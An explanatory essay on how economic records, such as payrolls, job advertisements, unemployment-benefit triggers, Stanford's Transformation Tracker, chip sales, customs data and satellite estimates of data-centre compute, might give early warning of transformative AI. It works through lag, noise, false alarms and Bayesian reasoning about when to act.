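# Early warning of transformative AI: passive data compared with mandated disclosure

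## What is an early warning of transformative AI, and where could it come from?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. An early warning would be a signal in economic records that crosses a threshold months before the large effects arrive. The time between the crossing and those effects is the signal's lead time. If the signal crosses its threshold when no AI-driven change is under way, it is a false alarm. Researchers have looked for such signals in payrolls, job advertisements, tax filings and the usage logs of AI companies. Some politicians also want firms to report on AI directly.

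The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky used it in 2016, in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Such AI need not match people at everything. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most readers underestimated the size of change this implies, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed far more after the Industrial Revolution than they did as a result of the Black Death or the two world wars.

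A comparison with the eighteenth century is hard to check against quarterly data, so economists have proposed a numerical threshold. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports their definition, AI is transformative if this productivity grows at least three to five times as fast as its historical average. If that average were 1 per cent a year, productivity would double in about 70 years, compared with 23 years at 3 per cent and 14 at 5 per cent. Federal Reserve Governor Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, cites an estimate that AI could add between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Even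 the top of that range, which would match the internet boom of the late 1990s, would fall well short of the threshold.

Productivity is a poor source of early warning because statisticians can calculate it only once the output exists, so a warning has to come from evidence available earlier. They may also miss part of it because, as Coyle and Poquiz argue, official data poorly reflect how AI changes business processes, service quality and the organisation of work.

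### What months of notice would be worth

Early warning is valuable to a government largely because it gives time to repair systems that take months to fix. Many American states run unemployment insurance on old computer systems. During the pandemic these were overwhelmed by claims, took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly, according to *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sells AI and so has a stake in how governments respond to it, but its plan is unusually specific about which policies to adopt at each level of unemployment. At around 5 per cent, the government would prepare with measures such as wage insurance and training grants. At around 10 per cent, it would lengthen unemployment benefits and support rules that slow the displacement of workers. Above historical peaks, Anthropic expects a need for lasting income support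 and new taxes to pay for it.

Unemployment is a weak trigger for policy because it rises late. Anthropic notes that one of its measures, investment accounts for every American, will matter only if it starts before disruption is visible. It therefore wants a small government unit to flag early signals. In July 2026, more than 200 economists made a similar case in a statement called "We Must Act Now", arguing that institutions cannot be improvised halfway through the transformation (Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*).

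The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* recommends getting unemployment insurance and other automatic stabilisers ready for shocks of any cause, which would reduce the need for early warnings. A government that had subsidised radiologists, expecting AI to replace them first, would have wasted the money. This reasoning is persuasive about subsidies for particular occupations, but it is less useful to a central bank, for which the cause of a shock matters a great deal.

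If unemployment rose by a percentage point in half a year during an ordinary recession, the central bank would cut interest rates. But a cut cannot bring back work if AI has permanently reduced the demand for it, and Barr warns that policymakers could find it hard to distinguish the two cases in real time. His fellow governor Lisa Cook said that rate cuts might not relieve this kind of unemployment without adding to inflation, according to Bloomberg's *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss* (2026). By November 2026 Fed Chair Kevin Warsh had set up a task force on AI, jobs and interest rates, according to EconoTimes' *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates*. Its participants disagreed about how far AI would change employment.

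US federal law and some state laws already require employers to give workers advance notice of a large layoff or closure, known as a WARN notice. According to OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now*, this gives the people affected extra time to look for work and information about the benefits and training open to them. A student choosing a degree would need notice years ahead, and has more to lose without it, because people who enter a weak labour market can earn less for a long time afterwards.

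### The chain from compute to output

Transformative AI would affect the economy in stages, and most of the organizations involved keep records. It would begin with purchases of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Developers would use new models for their own coding and research, then sell them to customers. Some customers would need fewer or different workers and would change their job advertisements. Hiring would fall and layoffs would rise. Eventually output would grow faster, and the division of income between wages and profits would shift.

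| Step | Record it creates | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Companies buy compute | Chip orders, capital spending, electricity use | Chip makers, data-centre owners, utilities |
| Developers use AI internally | Internal usage logs, code histories | The developers themselves |
| Customers use AI | Usage logs, subscription payments | AI developers, payment companies |
| Firms advertise fewer or different jobs | Job advertisements | Job boards and the companies that collect their listings |
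| Hiring falls | Payroll entries; wage records, which are employers' quarterly reports of each worker's pay | Payroll processors, state unemployment-insurance agencies |
| Layoffs rise | WARN notices, claims for unemployment benefit | State labour departments |
| Output and income shares move | Tax returns, company accounts, national accounts | Tax authorities, statistical agencies |

*The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* (Goodger and Wierzbicka, 2026) reports that European officials and economists at a workshop in Brussels in June 2026 prioritised signals from several points along this chain: junior vacancies, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, changes in the structure of firms, and labour's share of GDP. AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Labour's share of GDP is at the very end of the chain, so it can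 confirm a change but gives little early warning of one.

The steps need not come in this order. Unemployment in the United States has risen more since late 2022 in occupations with high AI exposure, especially among the young. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, traced the difference to people taking longer to find work rather than losing jobs faster. Someone watching only for layoffs would have missed this rise, whatever its cause.

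Firms' expectations of AI can also run ahead of their use of it. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026) cites a survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries. Around nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity in their firms over the past three years, but only about four in ten expected no effect over the next three. A firm that has seen no effect but expects one might stop advertising jobs before it uses much AI.

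Two of Barr's scenarios depart from this sequence in other ways. In a "jobless boom", start-ups built around AI drive companies that fail to adapt out of business, so the layoffs occur at firms with no AI use on record. In the other, AI stalls for lack of training data, electricity or capital after investors have already paid for data centres. Chip purchases would then have risen sharply without a transformation following. Even a firm that adopts AI successfully may look like a failure at first, because manufacturers' productivity tends to fall after they adopt a new technology and rise only later.

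A recession could compress the whole sequence. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites a finding that up to 90 per cent of job losses from automation occur in the first year of recessions. The figure is second-hand and an upper bound. Even if the true share is only half that, hiring could fall and layoffs rise within the same few months, and a fall in job advertisements would give little advance warning of either.

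### Passive data and mandated disclosure

Most of the records in the table are passive data, by-products of other business that researchers later reused to track AI's effects. Employers run payrolls to pay people, for example, and job boards post vacancies to fill them. Administrative data are the passive data that come from running payrolls, taxes and benefits. They can be held by a government, like a state's wage records, or by a company, like the files of ADP, a large private payroll processor.

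Mandated disclosure is a report that the law requires a firm to make specifically about AI, such as how many jobs AI replaced. Tax returns are also compulsory, but they count as passive data because firms don't have to report anything about AI in them. One form can contain both. In January 2025 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, directed the state labour department to add a checkbox to its WARN notice on which employers must indicate whether AI caused the layoff. The date and the number of workers on that notice are passive data, while the checkbox answer is a mandated disclosure.

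Goodger and Wierzbicka want AI companies to give researchers access to their usage data, arguing that these companies have little reason to be open and profit when people assume AI is inevitable at work. Under the same distinction, such a duty would compel access to passive data rather than mandate disclosure, because the companies would hand over existing logs without having to characterise them. Anthropic's call for AI developers and other firms to report on "workforce effects" is closer to mandated disclosure, because someone at the firm would have to decide what counts as an effect.

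Deciding what to measure is harder than it sounds. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau changed a survey question from whether firms used AI "in the production of goods and services" to whether they used it "in any business function". The share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 per cent. Goldschlag found estimates of American firms' AI use in 2025 that ranged from 9 to 78 per cent, depending on the source and how it defined AI. Legislators drafting a disclosure law face the same difficulty with wording, and firms may also face consequences for their answers.

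### Four tests and one invented firm

All of these records can be judged on lag (how late they are), noise (how much they fluctuate for unrelated reasons), manipulability (who could distort them), and attribution (whether they can establish that AI was the cause).

A hypothetical accounting firm in Ohio has 400 staff. It advertises for trainees every February and takes on about 20 of them in September. One January the partners notice that AI now drafts most of what trainees used to draft, and they decide to hire no trainees that year, without dismissing anyone.

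Lag is the time between an event and the publication of data that show it. The first part runs from the event to the record. The job advertisements are missing in February, a month after the decision, but the payroll looks normal until September, when 20 expected hires are missing from it. The second part runs from record to publication. Lightcast, a company that gathers job postings from some 51,000 websites, updates its full data every two weeks, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025). The near-complete official count of American jobs, which draws on employers' unemployment-insurance reports, comes out about six months late. The missing hires would show up in that count around the following March, 14 months after the partners met. A third part runs from first publication to final revision, when an agency corrects its early figures. Agencies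 receive the underlying tax reports almost as soon as employers file them, and could publish preliminary totals sooner if they accepted larger revisions.

One firm's decision proves nothing because its intake also varies by chance. Suppose it varies around the average of 20 with a standard deviation of 5. A drop of two trainees would be impossible to distinguish from that variation. Across 100 similar firms whose intakes vary independently, the standard deviation of the average shrinks to 5 divided by the square root of 100, or 0.5, so a drop of two per firm stands out at four standard deviations. Sample size therefore matters. The monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate covers about 65,000 households, which Goldschlag warns is too few to follow programmers aged 22 to 25. ADP's records cover more than 25 million employees, and economists have used them to find a fall in young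 workers' employment in exposed occupations. But ADP's clients are not a cross-section of all employers, and a larger sample does not average out a shock that hits every firm at once, such as a rise in interest rates.

Manipulability depends on what a false entry would cost and who would gain from it. The accounting firm could spend almost nothing to leave an advertisement online for posts it doesn't intend to fill, but if it reported 20 invented salaries, it would have to pay tax on them. It has the most freedom when stating its reasons, and might tell clients that AI made the trainees unnecessary while telling a regulator that business was slow. Blaming or crediting AI for a decision that had other causes is known as AI-washing. The holder of the data also has interests, and a private company can stop publishing its statistics whenever they are no longer profitable.

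Attribution means deciding how much of a change AI caused, and payroll records can't settle this because they don't show why a post went unfilled. Perhaps the firm also lost a large client that winter, or had moved to remote work and found juniors harder to train. Goldschlag cites research in which working from home predicted the decline in early-career hiring more robustly than AI did. Asking the partners this year would settle the matter, because they still remember the meeting. After several years of new software, new clients and reorganised teams, they might be unable to say how AI had affected their headcount. New York's checkbox would not capture the decision even now, since a firm that lays nobody off has no notice to file.

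## How can a real warning be told from a false alarm?

Suppose a statistician tracks trainee intake at 100 firms like the one in Ohio, and that in ordinary years their average intake is normally distributed around 20 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that once AI begins replacing trainees, it lowers that average by 1, with the same variation around it. The statistician must choose how large a drop sets off the alarm. The hit rate is the share of real changes that set it off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary years that do. Four thresholds perform as follows.

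| Alarm if average intake falls by at least | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 trainees | 93% | 31% |
| 0.5 trainees | 84% | 16% |
| 1 trainee | 50% | 2% |
| 1.5 trainees | 16% | 0.1% |

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A worthless signal produces a diagonal line, because it goes off as often in ordinary years as in years of real change. The area under the curve measures the signal's quality, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect signal. This area equals the chance that the signal is stronger in a randomly chosen year of real change than in a randomly chosen ordinary year. For the trainee data, it is 0.92.

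Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both takes more data, and one way to get it is to wait. With two years of intake instead of one, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.5 to 0.35, provided the two years vary independently. A threshold that still catches 84 per cent of real changes would then give a false alarm about 3 per cent of the time, down from 16 per cent. But the warning comes a year later, which is two thirds of the lead time if the large effects arrive 18 months after the first drop.

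Waiting also helps less when one bad year tends to follow another. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two years, the false-alarm rate falls only to about 10 per cent. Following more firms would avoid the delay, but shocks that affect all of them could still cause false alarms.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a good indicator can give mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a large AI-driven change is under way, and an indicator has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. In 1,000 such situations, 50 would involve a real change, and the alarm would go off in 40 of them. It would also go off in 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the probability of a real change from 5 per cent to about 30 per cent.

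Bayes' theorem gives the same result in odds. The starting odds are 1 to 19, and an alarm multiplies them by 8, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, to give 8 to 19. If no alarm goes off, the probability falls to about 1 per cent.

The starting figure of 5 per cent is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. After the same alarm, someone who began at 1 per cent would reach only 7 per cent, while someone who began at 20 per cent would reach 67 per cent. Two economists can therefore agree on how reliable an indicator is and still disagree about whether its latest alarm is real. The false-alarm rate also has to be stated for a particular period, because a monthly indicator with a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, independent of other months, would produce at least one false alarm in 72 per cent of ordinary years.

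Whether 30 per cent is high enough to act on depends on the cost of each mistake. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from a research organisation that studies AI policy, describes both: overreacting could misallocate resources, and preparing too little could leave workers without support. Let F be the cost of acting when no change is under way. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that action would have prevented, less what the action itself would have cost. If the probability of a real change is p, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p)F and the expected loss from doing nothing is pM. Acting is better when

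p > F / (F + M).

When an alarm has a 30 per cent chance of being real, a government should act if a miss would cost more than about 2.4 times as much as a false alarm. Repairing the old computers that pay unemployment benefits is cheap, and useful in any recession. If a miss would cost 20 times as much as a false alarm, acting is justified above a 4.8 per cent chance, so the government should start the repairs before any alarm goes off. Retraining an entire occupation might waste as much money as it could save, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent, so the alarm would not justify it.

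How bad a miss is compared with a false alarm also determines where the statistician should set the alarm. With a 5 per cent starting probability, the best threshold for the trainee data is a drop of half a trainee if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and nearly a whole trainee if it is only three times as bad.

The rule treats the choice as acting now or never, but a government can usually wait another month for more data. It should wait if the delay would do less harm than the mistakes that the extra data would prevent.

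### A trigger for unemployment benefits

Legislators can also set a threshold in law in advance. On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would extend unemployment benefits if the jobless rate jumps. Wyden calls the present system "brittle and out of date" in the committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 per cent, compared with up to 26 weeks now.

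The bill builds on one from 2025. The Office of Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out the earlier bill's triggers. A state's unemployed would get 13 extra weeks of benefits if the three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5 per cent in the state or the country, or if the national average rose at least half a percentage point above its lowest level of the preceding 12 months. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5 per cent, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5. These weeks would come on top of at least 26 regular ones, whereas CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes the new bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks.

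Some of these conditions would be met much sooner than others. If unemployment started at 4 per cent and rose by a quarter of a point every month, it would meet the half-point condition in the third month, the 5.5 per cent condition in the seventh and the 8.5 per cent condition in the nineteenth. However, the half-point condition can miss a slow rise. If unemployment rose from 4 per cent by only 0.03 points a month, it would never meet the half-point condition, and would take more than four years to reach 5.5 per cent.

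A false alarm does relatively little harm here because the money goes only to people who are out of work, and they would need the extra weeks just as much if an ordinary recession set off the trigger. The trigger therefore doesn't require anyone to decide whether technology caused a particular job loss. Another part of the 2026 bill, the Transition Wages programme, would require that decision because it would give up to 26 additional weeks of support to people retraining after technological change displaced them.

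Young people whom the accounting firms never hired have not lost a job, and they may have earned too little to qualify for regular benefits. The 2025 bill would have paid new entrants to the labour force an allowance of $250 a week, and the 2026 bill also includes a jobseeker's allowance. Its prospects are poor. Blake noted in October that Democrats lacked a Senate majority and that the bill might have little chance in the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

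### Payroll revisions as a recession signal

Because unemployment rises late, market analysts have looked for turning points in less obvious data, including revisions to monthly payroll figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, and in effect assumes that the missing firms resemble the rest. Erica Groshen, a former head of the bureau, argued that this works poorly when many firms are switching from hiring to cutting jobs. Revisions should then become larger, follow the direction of the economy and be correlated from one month to the next.

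Quinlan and Pinheiro tested this idea at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in *BLS Payroll Revisions* (2025). They measured the difference between the first and third payroll estimates for about 550 months from 1979 onwards, a period with six recessions. They then used statistical models to estimate the chance of a recession one to twelve months ahead.

The size of the revision did not predict recessions at any of these horizons. Very large downward revisions, those in the lowest tenth, seemed to raise the chance of a recession over the next eight months. But when the economists left out the 1980 recession by starting the data in September 1981, this result held only one month ahead. Many large revisions were false alarms, and revisions were small during the Great Recession.

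Groshen's point about correlation had more support. Quinlan and Pinheiro estimated, over a moving window of 18 months, how strongly each month's revision depended on the previous one. The estimate was statistically significant more often in recessions, but usually only after they had begun. It missed the recessions of 2001 and 2008 and gave false positives in August 2003 and April 2024, although changes in BLS methods complicate the 2003 result. Quinlan and Pinheiro also compared this measure with three others by the area under the ROC curve.

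| Indicator | Recession in the current month | Recession 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of payroll revisions | 0.735 | 0.543 |
| Initial jobless claims | 0.895 | 0.519 |
| Chicago Fed National Activity Index | 0.957 | 0.620 |
| Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Index | 0.985 | 0.619 |

Someone shown one recession month and one month of growth could use initial jobless claims, which are new applications for unemployment benefit, to identify the recession about nine times in ten. The two indices did better still by combining many series, which in the Aruoba-Diebold-Scotti Index include jobless claims. Recognising a recession in the month it happens is useful because the committee that officially dates American recessions announces them 12 to 18 months late. But both claims and revisions were within one standard error of a coin toss at forecasting recessions a year ahead.

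These comparisons use the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Quinlan and Pinheiro also ran a harder test, in which they fitted the model first to the period from June 1980 to December 1998, then moved the window forward and forecast months outside it. The correlation measure missed all three turning points when the alarm was set at a 50 per cent chance of recession. It beat chance on the ROC curve only up to four months ahead, and did worse than the Conference Board's index of leading indicators at every horizon.

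Jobless claims might be a less reliable warning of AI's effects on employment than they were of recessions. A firm that stops hiring without laying anyone off generates no new claims. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims did not rise when unemployment rose in 2026.

### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

Six recessions were barely enough to test these indicators. No AI-driven transformation has occurred, so nobody can measure how often an indicator would catch one. Economists can still estimate the false-alarm rate by working out how often an indicator would signal a transformation if the economy carried on as before. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) explains this approach, which the Transformation Tracker uses.

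The tracker builds on a 2021 paper by William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics. Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a singularity, a boundary beyond which advances in computing and AI would make growth rise rapidly, and proposed six tests:

- Capital can easily replace labour in production.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
- The ratio of capital to output rises, perhaps at an accelerating rate.
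- Information technology becomes a larger share of capital.
- More productivity growth escapes the standard economic accounts.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford researchers kept the second, third and fifth tests. They dropped the first and last because the data are hard to obtain or interpret, and the fourth, the ratio of capital to output, because it could move in either direction. The ratio would rise if firms built up capital long before it raised output much, but it would fall if each unit of capital produced ever more in a fully automated economy. The researchers then added measures of output, labour productivity, interest rates, energy and capital's share along supply chains. The resulting 12 measures stood as follows on 1 July 2026.

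| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence (2) | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private fixed assets |
| Mild evidence (4) | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral (6) | Growth in output, total factor productivity, labour productivity and energy use; capital's share along the supply chain for electronics, and for whichever sector has the highest |

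To reach these readings, the researchers first arrange each series so that an increase points towards transformation. They convert shares, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, to a scale with no upper limit. They then fit a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. The model allows for persistence, the tendency of a value above the trend to be followed by another.

The next step is a bootstrap, which uses simulation to measure uncertainty. The computer generates an artificial history from the fitted model and refits the model to it. This allows for slight error in the original trend line. The computer then uses the refitted model to simulate values for the years after 2019, assuming that the trend stopped in 2010 and the series has fluctuated around its 2010 level since. Repeating this many times gives a range of values that could arise without a transformation.

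Finally, the researchers compare the latest one-year average of the real data with one-year averages of the simulated data. A value at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. A value at or below the 20th counts as evidence against transformation, and anything else is neutral.

### Six signals where chance predicts 2.4

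If all 12 series had merely fluctuated around their 2010 levels, each would have a 20 per cent chance of a mild or strong reading. Chance alone would produce 2.4 such readings on average, including 0.6 strong ones. The July update had six, two of them strong. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports five in May. Chance would also put an average of 2.4 series in the category of evidence against transformation, but in July there were none.

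If the 12 series were independent, six or more readings above the 80th percentile would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But the series overlap heavily. Output growth enters both productivity measures, two indicators concern energy, and software appears in two of the asset shares. In the extreme case of four groups of three, where the series within each group moved identically, the expected number of readings above the 80th percentile would still be 2.4, but the chance of six or more would rise to 18 per cent. The true chance probably lies between the two, and estimating it would require simulating all the series together.

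Long-running trends are a bigger problem. Suppose a share has risen by 0.2 percentage points a year since long before modern AI, with fluctuations of about 1 point around its trend. By 2026 it would be 3.2 points above its 2010 level, far beyond the 95th percentile, even if the trend had never changed. Both strong readings come from shares with long-running upward trends. The researchers note that capital's share of income, like the share of software and research in fixed assets, "continues its historical upward trend without signs of abatement".

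The researchers chose the 2010 baseline because they regard the persistence of a trend as evidence in itself. This is reasonable for measuring how far the economy has moved towards one dominated by capital. But an early warning has to show that something new has begun, and a series that would have crossed the threshold anyway doesn't show that. Without the two strong readings, four of the remaining ten series are above the 80th percentile, when two would be expected by chance. If the ten series were independent, four or more would be that high by chance about 12 per cent of the time. The researchers themselves see no decisive evidence of transformation.

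### Why these totals confirm a change late

The Stanford researchers chose direct measures of economic impact over what they call "more leading, speculative indicators". This makes a strong reading harder to dismiss but also delays it. Publishing the data takes time, and there are several other causes of delay, including the use of a one-year average. If annual growth jumped from 2 to 4 per cent, the average would reach only 2.5 per cent after three months and would take a full year to show the whole change.

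National totals also dilute a change that begins in one part of the economy. If an industry that produces 5 per cent of output doubled its growth from 2 to 4 per cent, national growth would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

The asset shares also move slowly because they measure everything firms own, including equipment bought years ago. If firms replaced a tenth of their equipment each year, and computers went from a tenth of those purchases to a fifth, computers' share of all equipment would rise only from 10 to 11 per cent in the first year.

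Real interest rates are the exception, because they could rise before output does. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so they demand a higher return for lending. The tracker measures this with the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds, which can move as soon as investors' expectations change. The July reading was mild. But this signal works only if investors see the transformation coming, and the yield can also rise because the government is borrowing more or the central bank is fighting inflation.

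## What do chip purchases, data centres and electricity use reveal?

Companies buy AI chips based on what they expect to earn from them, so chip purchases, like bond yields, can rise long before output does. The data centres that hold the chips also take time to build, so visible construction can give early notice of new capacity. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, workers began clearing land in May 2024, and the first building was fully running about 16 months later, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a public database run by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

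Companies rarely publish how many chips they own or where they keep them. Outsiders estimate this from several kinds of record.

| Evidence | Typical lag | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales | 3 weeks to 4 months after the sale | Chip counts may be 1.5 times too high or too low |
| Buyers' capital spending | 1 to 4 months | Totals are accurate but include spending unrelated to AI |
| Customs records | 5 weeks for US monthly data; over 2 years for some world data | Codes include other chips and miss smuggled ones |
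| Building permits | None: they come a year or more before the site runs | Plans change |
| Satellite images | Up to about 3 months from image to estimate | Power usually within a factor of 1.4; chip numbers less certain |
| Electricity use | Hours for a whole grid; a year or so for data centres alone | Totals mix AI with other uses |

### Chip sales and capital spending

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. It published the figure 23 days later. Buyers need time to install the chips, and Epoch AI generally assumes a delay of one quarter.

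Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's revenue among its chip models, using managers' comments to investors, and then dividing each amount by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8 per cent too high and 15 per cent too low. Nvidia's sales are the easiest to estimate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its figures for Amazon's chips, which rest on indirect evidence, as the least certain. Growth is easier to measure than the number of chips, because an error in the assumed price affects each year's figure in much the same way.

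Changes in accounting categories can still distort growth figures. Nvidia first reported sales of $37.9 billion to "hyperscale" customers, the largest cloud and internet companies, for the quarter to April 2026. Three months later it had reclassified some sales, raising that figure to $43.1 billion and the figure for the previous quarter from $33.8 billion to $42.2 billion. Reported growth between the two quarters therefore fell from 12 per cent to 2 per cent, although total data-centre sales had not changed.

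Misstating revenue is illegal, which discourages manipulation. But US securities regulators are investigating Nvidia's accounting practices, according to press reports summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Any errors it found would affect every compute estimate based on Nvidia's revenue.

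According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, buyers' accounts show that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth in spending would then depend more on lenders and investors, and could stop if they lost confidence, even if AI kept improving.

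Demand shows up earlier at chip factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, publishes its revenue about ten days after each month ends, but the total also includes chips for phones and other products. Epoch AI estimates how much of the supply of silicon wafers and memory goes into AI chips, but it works backwards from chip sales, so its estimates cannot give earlier warning than the sales data.

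### Customs records

The US publishes trade figures about five weeks after each month ends. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to identify which detailed US customs codes cover goods for building and running AI infrastructure. These goods made up 23 per cent of US imports in 2025. Their imports had grown by 73 per cent since 2023, compared with 3 per cent for all other goods. The two began to diverge in early 2024.

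Worldwide comparisons have to use broader trade codes. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) counts $304 billion of chip imports in 2023 under a code that covers processors and controllers of all kinds. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same year was $47.5 billion, so most of that trade was probably in other chips. The figures were also more than two years old when OEC compiled them in March 2026.

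Smugglers avoid US export controls by sending chips to China through other countries, and customs records can miss the last part of the journey. Epoch AI therefore estimates smuggling twice, once from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from evidence of their resale in China. The ranges of the two estimates overlap substantially. C4ADS (2026), an organisation that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

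### Permits and satellite images

Data centres keep diesel generators in case the grid fails. These pollute the air, so American developers normally need an air-quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators they plan to install. The generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak power, although some of the largest AI sites have much less backup. Developers can also change their plans. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI intended to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but moved the extra capacity elsewhere, and that Microsoft is now working with the developer, Crusoe, on an adjacent 900-megawatt site.

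Satellite images show what the developer has built. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so most modern sites have large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI counts the units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat they can remove, then uses that to estimate the power of the equipment inside. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

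The method is less reliable when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. They cannot yet apply the model to Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the institute's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes its work harder to reproduce.

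Small sites are easy to overlook. The database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, but the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent. The world total could therefore be 1.3 to 3.3 times what the database records.

### From 103 megawatts to 127,000 H100s

The computing equipment in the first Abilene building can draw 103 megawatts. Each of its Blackwell chips draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's power by 1.74 to allow for the other processors, memory and networking equipment it needs, which gives about 2.09 kilowatts per chip. The number of chips is then

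103,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW ≈ 49,000.

This is close to the 50,000 chips in the institute's own estimate for the building, for which it had information from Crusoe.

Analysts compare chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A Blackwell chip has the capacity of about 2.5 H100s, so 50,000 Blackwell chips have the capacity of about 125,000 H100s. The database, which uses a more exact ratio, lists 127,000. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI, so the building can perform at most about 2.5 × 10^20.

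An analyst with only a satellite image would be much less sure. The institute's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. For this building, that would mean a range of 35,000 to 69,000 chips, even if the analyst guessed the type of chip correctly.

Companies sometimes confirm such estimates later. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the Abilene chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 megawatts, or 103 each. By November Epoch AI estimated that all eight were running, with about a million H100-equivalents that had cost $31 billion.

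### The gap between the US and China

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) could tell that some of the buildings were running because one satellite image showed coloured "ghosts" left by moving fans and another showed water vapour over a cooling tower. To work out which chips were inside, they assumed that Huawei installed the chips it was selling four months before each building opened.

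Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent as many as Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 36,000 to 141,000, so the gap is far larger than the uncertainty. The estimate was also reasonably quick. It included the third building by 6 November 2026, 80 days after a satellite photographed that building in operation on 18 August.

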